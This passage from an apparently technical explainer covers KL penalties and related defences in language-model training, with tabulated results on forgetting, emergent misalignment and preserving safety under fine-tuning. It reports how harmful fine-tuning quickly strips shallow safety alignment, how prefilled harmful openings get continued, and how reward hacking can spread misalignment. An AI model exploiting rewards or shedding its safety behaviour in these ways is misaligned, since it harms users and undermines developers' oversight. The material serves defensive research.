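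These findings are consistent with the calculation above because the data are different. Supervised training on a new task minimises forward KL toward that task's answers, so nothing in the loss preserves abilities that the new data leave out. InstructGPT's pretraining term worked because the added text covered the old abilities. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy and, according to Lambert, can shift a few of its existing behaviours toward the reward without changing the others.

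Forward KL may still be useful as a measurement. Lambert reports that Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) measured it by averaging the log-ratio over the *initial* model's answers to prompts from the new task only. This average correlated with how much the model had forgotten on earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. A developer who penalises reverse KL could therefore monitor forward KL as a warning of forgetting, although a correlation across training runs doesn't show that penalising forward KL would help.

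### Using both, and the cost of mediocre demonstrations

Since the two directions penalise different failures, it makes sense to combine them. In the running example, let training maximise the proxy reward, minus β times the reverse KL, plus the log-probability of one demonstrated answer. The true reward at the optimum depends on which answer we demonstrate:

| | No demonstration | Careful answer demonstrated | Plain answer demonstrated |
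|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | −10 | −8.14 | −8.78 |
| KL penalty, β = 4 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 1.58 |

Without the KL penalty, the likelihood term stops the demonstrated answer from disappearing, but the policy still gives the exploit more than 85% of the time. With both terms and a good demonstration, the policy does better than it would with a KL penalty of any strength alone. The KL penalty still has to be strong enough, since at β = 1 adding the careful demonstration lowers the exploit's probability only from 74% to 38%, and the true reward is −2.1.

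When the likelihood term uses the plain answer as its demonstration, the policy becomes slightly worse than the reference, even though the exploit stays below 1%. The term shifts probability from a better answer to an adequate one. The same can happen with preference data, because the preferred answer is only the better of two and may still be poor.

Yang and colleagues tested a severe case of imitating poor answers by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the *rejected* answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of a preference dataset. They then used the damaged model as both the starting point and the reference for training on the remaining pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

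| Share of data used to damage the model | DPO | Reference margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The larger margin helped a great deal but did not undo the damage. The same method scored 34.0% from the original model with the same judge, although that run also had more pairs to train on. In this experiment the model learned to imitate poor answers before preference training, whereas a likelihood term would make it imitate them during that training. The result therefore indicates that such a term would lower scores, but not by how much, and it covers only one model.

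Even good demonstrations can hold a policy back if it could learn to write better answers than they contain. Asadi and colleagues observed that raising the preferred answer's probability did not always produce the best final model. The best results usually came when some answers outside the dataset gained probability. A strong likelihood term on the recorded answers leaves less probability for those other answers.

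## Protecting safe behaviour when training data is narrow or harmful

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than training from feedback. Supervised training raises the probability of every answer in its data, even answers the model would never write, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the policy already produces. Harmful demonstrations can therefore change a model very quickly, and a penalty strength that works against them may not suit reinforcement learning. The general mechanisms are more likely to apply to reinforcement learning too. In both kinds of training, the model uses the same parameters for different prompts, so learning one task can change its behaviour on others, and a constraint preserves the reference policy's behaviour, whether good or bad.

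### How a narrow task spoils behaviour elsewhere

Training a model on one narrow harmful task can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, in 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite cases of emergent misalignment where the training data looked much less dangerous, including examples of harmless reward hacking. The reward hacking case is the most closely related to training from feedback, because a policy that learns to exploit its reward produces similar examples itself. They also cite evidence that emergent misalignment occurs in reinforcement learning.

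Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads beyond the training task because general misalignment takes a smaller parameter update than misalignment on that task alone, and is a more stable solution. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo's team suppressed this spread with a KL penalty toward the original model, but that general misalignment returned after a little training without the penalty. If so, the penalty keeps the model away from the general solution without making that solution harder to reach, so developers would have to keep the penalty in place during later training.

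### KL compared with other defences

Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. GPT-4o-mini then scored the model's answers to general questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

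The KL defence added λ times the KL from the original model to the supervised loss. The other main defences were:

- *Persona vectors*, which add a direction associated with an "evil" personality to the model's internal activations during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction themselves.
- *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. The prompt is absent afterwards.
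- *Interleaving*, which mixes harmless general examples into the training data. One version picks them at random. Another picks those that deliberately misaligned models find much less probable than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals. A third uses the original model's own answers to general prompts.

The table averages the results over the four datasets, with λ = 0.1 and 5% extra data for interleaving.

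| Defence | 7B, misaligned on general questions | 7B, harmful on the trained task | 32B, misaligned on general questions | 32B, harmful on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
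| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |
| Interleaving, model's own answers | 2.4% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 42.9% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the spread in both models. It also halved the harmful answers on the trained task. Kaczér and colleagues count this against it because they want a defence that doesn't interfere with the customer's task, but a developer who never wanted the harmful advice would count it as an advantage. Another defence, penalising changes in the model's internal activations, had almost no effect on the spread.

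The researchers rate interleaving with selected data as the best method overall. In the larger model, however, the KL penalty left fewer misaligned answers than adding 5% selected data did. Selected data did better only in larger amounts, with 0.3% of answers misaligned when the researchers added 50%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may not be reliable.

Much of the difference between the KL penalty and interleaving comes from the prompts they use. The KL penalty is computed only on the training examples, so it directly hinders learning of the trained task and protects other behaviour only through the shared parameters. Interleaving does not penalise the trained task and adds a likelihood term on other prompts. When the added answers come from the original model, that term estimates forward KL on those prompts. In the 32B model, interleaving such answers cut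 misaligned answers from 30.3% to 5.1% with almost no change on the trained task. A developer who wants to protect general behaviour should therefore measure divergence on general prompts as well as on the training data.

The strength of the KL penalty matters too, as these results for the 7B model and the medical dataset show:

| λ | Misaligned on general questions | Harmful on medical questions |
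|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |

At λ = 0.03, the model fully learned the medical task, but half the spread remained. No tested value removed the spread without also reducing performance on the medical task.

### Harmless tasks that contradict the model's habits

A KL penalty can also block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues built a set of arithmetic problems called OpSwap, in which the operator symbols change meaning. In the first altered version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so the correct answer to 4 + 2 is 8. The other two also change the meaning of the minus and division signs.

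| Training | Usual symbols | First altered version | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Supervised, no defence | 37.0% | 30.0% | 34.3% | 37.7% |
| With the KL penalty | 48.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| With selected general data | 37.1% | 36.1% | 32.5% | 38.5% |

With the penalty, the model learned none of the altered versions, while every other defence left learning intact.

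The loss formula doesn't fully explain this failure. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token once in a million times. At λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives that token a probability of about 69% with a reverse-KL penalty, or 91% with a forward-KL penalty. The objective therefore favours learning the new rule. If the original model gives the correct token only once in a trillion times, the reverse-KL figure drops to 37%. Because an answer needs several correct tokens in a row, this would lower the score a great deal, but a score of zero suggests that details of the training, such as how the program averages the penalty over tokens, also contributed.

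A more realistic test gave the opposite result. The model answered questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and initially got none exactly right. Ordinary training raised its score to 41.6%, and training with the KL penalty raised it to 44.6%. One possible reason is that the model had no strong predictions to unlearn in Faroese, whereas in OpSwap it strongly predicted the usual arithmetic answers. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would obstruct real customers' tasks.

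They also ran a small reinforcement learning test, training a 3B Qwen model on school mathematics problems with GRPO. Without a penalty, accuracy on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three runs, rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty, it reached 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61.3% at β = 1. Alternating with supervised batches of general data, in the 5% version, gave 91.3%. A strong persona vector cut accuracy to 38.3%, so a defence that works well in supervised training can fail badly when the policy generates its own answers. The training data were harmless, so the test measured how each defence affects learning but not how it affects misalignment.

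### Holding the first tokens most tightly

A constraint can be strict where it matters for safety and loose elsewhere. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety in many models depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Safety training can make a harmful answer improbable just by making its opening words improbable. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time.

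Fine-tuning can quickly undo this shallow protection. When the same model was trained on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its rate of harmful replies to test requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The KL divergence from the original model was much larger at the first few tokens than later in the reply, because the original model had assigned the lowest probability to the harmful openings.

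Their remedy replaces the usual supervised loss for the token at position t with

−(2/β_t) ln σ(β_t ln [p(y_t)/q(y_t)])

where q is the safety-trained model and β_t sets the strength of the constraint at that position. The gradient is the ordinary supervised gradient multiplied by

2/(1 + (p/q)^β_t)

This weight is 1 at the start, when p equals q, and shrinks as training makes the token more probable than it was. Qi, Panda and colleagues chose the values of β_t in this table:

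| Position in the reply | β_t | Weight once the token is twice as probable | Weight once it is ten times as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 83% | 48% |
| Tokens 2 to 5 | 2 | 40% | 2% |
| Later tokens | 0.1 | 97% | 89% |

Like PPO's clipping, this removes the incentive to keep raising a token's probability but doesn't push that probability back down. The loss can also be derived from a KL-penalised objective whose penalty strength differs at each position.

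After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT did so 1.9% and 81.6% of the time. The protection depends on harmful answers having recognisable openings. If the answers in the training data began normally and turned harmful in the second sentence, only the weak constraint on later tokens would apply to the harmful part.

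*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to protect by their identity instead of their position. It compares the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base model give to each token on harmful questions, and protects the 50 tokens with the largest differences.

### Penalising riskier examples more

The constraint can also vary between training examples. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use the loss

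(1 − β) × (supervised loss) + β × KL(p‖q)

with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s

The score s ranges from 0 (safe) to 1 (risky). A riskier batch gets a stronger KL penalty and less weight on matching the recorded answers. The stronger penalty has a similar effect to a tighter limit on the divergence, although the method sets no fixed limit.

The score comes from either a simple classifier or another language model, gpt-oss-20b. The classifier uses the model's internal activations after the model has processed the prompt and before it generates any text. Given one harmful and one harmless input chosen at random, the classifier ranks the harmful one higher more than 90% of the time. Gpt-oss-20b instead rates the harmfulness of generated answers from 1 to 5.

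In the running example, suppose the training data demonstrate the exploit and β can range from 0.1 to 0.9. The probabilities that minimise the loss are then:

| Risk score | β | Probability of the exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 94% | −9.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 18% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.2% | 1.2 |

The result depends almost entirely on whether the risk score is right. Even with the highest score, the exploit becomes 32 times as common as under the reference policy.

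Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes through the data. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers. "Token-wise" is Qi, Panda and colleagues' method, constrained SFT.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training | Token-wise | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 97.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
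| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 96.9% | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% | 96.9% | 14.0% | 9.1% |

Three other published defences left the rate between 59% and 89%. The adaptive method clearly beat the token-wise one on Phi and both Qwen models, and roughly matched it on the Llama models.

However, a dataset of only harmful examples is an easy case for an adaptive penalty, because an accurate risk score stays high throughout and the method behaves much like a strong fixed penalty. Adapting the strength should help more when harmful and harmless examples are mixed. Goel and colleagues also tested mixtures with as little as 1% harmful data, and report that the models stayed safe and remained competitive on ordinary instructions and mathematics.

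The datasets that cause emergent misalignment would be a harder test. In the legal, medical and security sets, the questions are innocent and only the answers are harmful, in deliberately subtle ways. A classifier that sees only the prompt would probably assign a low risk score and leave the penalty weak. A judge that reads generated answers has a better chance of detecting the harm, but only once the model has started to give bad answers.

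### PPO-style clipping in supervised training

The previous methods all measure change from a fixed safe model. *Proximal supervised fine-tuning* (PSFT) instead limits each update, as PPO does. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, start from the observation that supervised training is a policy-gradient method in which every recorded token has an advantage of 1. Putting that advantage into PPO's objective gives

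min(r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

where r compares the token's current probability with its probability under a recent copy of the policy. The copy has to keep moving, because a fixed one would limit how much the model can learn from the data.

The researchers trained two models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. They compared PSFT at ε = 0.28 with two baselines: ordinary supervised training, and the same training with a KL penalty of weight 0.5. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on seven others. It also gives the score on one of those seven, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

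| Model and training | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary supervised | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| With KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| PSFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary supervised | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| With KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| PSFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

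PSFT learned nearly as much mathematics as ordinary training and preserved far more of the model's ability to follow instructions. The KL penalty hardly helped, although its weight was five times the weight that blocked learning in OpSwap. The same nominal weight can therefore have very different effects in different programs and on different data.

The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning with mathematics rewards. The Llama model that started from PSFT averaged 62.0 on the other benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the one that started from ordinary supervised training. It was also slightly better at mathematics.

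These scores measure ability rather than safety. If the training data were harmful, clipping would still treat each harmful token as correct and raise its probability, only more slowly.

### When moving further makes safety last longer

So far, the safe choice has been to stay close to a model that already behaves well, but safety training starts with a model that doesn't and has to move away from it. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models safer, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. The safety reward fell as the later fine-tuning moved the models further from their safety-trained versions. The paper's method, FRPO, tries to prepare for this by maximising the reward of the worst policy that later training could reach within a KL limit.

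For a KL limit, that worst policy is p(y) exp(−r(y)/λ), rescaled to sum to 1. This is the familiar penalised optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. The training objective becomes

−λ ln [Σ p(y) exp(−r(y)/λ)] − β KL(p‖q)

where q is the model before safety training. A large λ gives the ordinary average reward, and a smaller one puts more weight on the worst answers.

In the running example, suppose the scorer is accurate and λ = 2. A policy that nearly always gives the careful answer but still uses the exploit 0.1% of the time has an average reward of 2.97, and the first term of the objective is 1.96. A second policy gives the careful answer 80% of the time and the plain answer 20%, and never uses the exploit. Its average reward is lower, at 2.60, but its first term is higher, at 2.41. FRPO would favour the second policy because later training would have no exploit to amplify. It would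 not protect against the exploit if the scorer were the original proxy, which gives the exploit a score of 10.

Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models with FRPO and with GRPO. After later fine-tuning on mathematics, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models, and the Mistral model's mathematics scores matched those of its GRPO counterpart. They also trained models on mathematics and then on programming. Mathematics accuracy fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after GRPO but only to 64.5% after FRPO at λ = 2, with equal programming scores.

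They also varied β during safety training. A weaker penalty and a larger KL from the earlier model preserved more of the safety reward after later fine-tuning, as long as the KL stayed low enough to preserve helpfulness and variety. They argue that a strong penalty leaves too little room to find a policy whose reward stays high when later training changes it. That argument is specific to FRPO's objective, so a larger KL might not bring the same benefit with ordinary GRPO.

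Qi, Panda and colleagues found a similar pattern with supervised safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, together with ordinary examples to preserve its other behaviour. This increased the KL divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it harmfully 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%. The model also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, although harmful data could still undo much of it.

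In both experiments, the extra distance was measured from a model that lacked the safe behaviour. The reference policy therefore needs to change between training stages. A developer who fine-tunes a safety-trained model should measure drift from that model, because a penalty for drifting from the version before safety training would pull the model back toward the behaviour that safety training removed.
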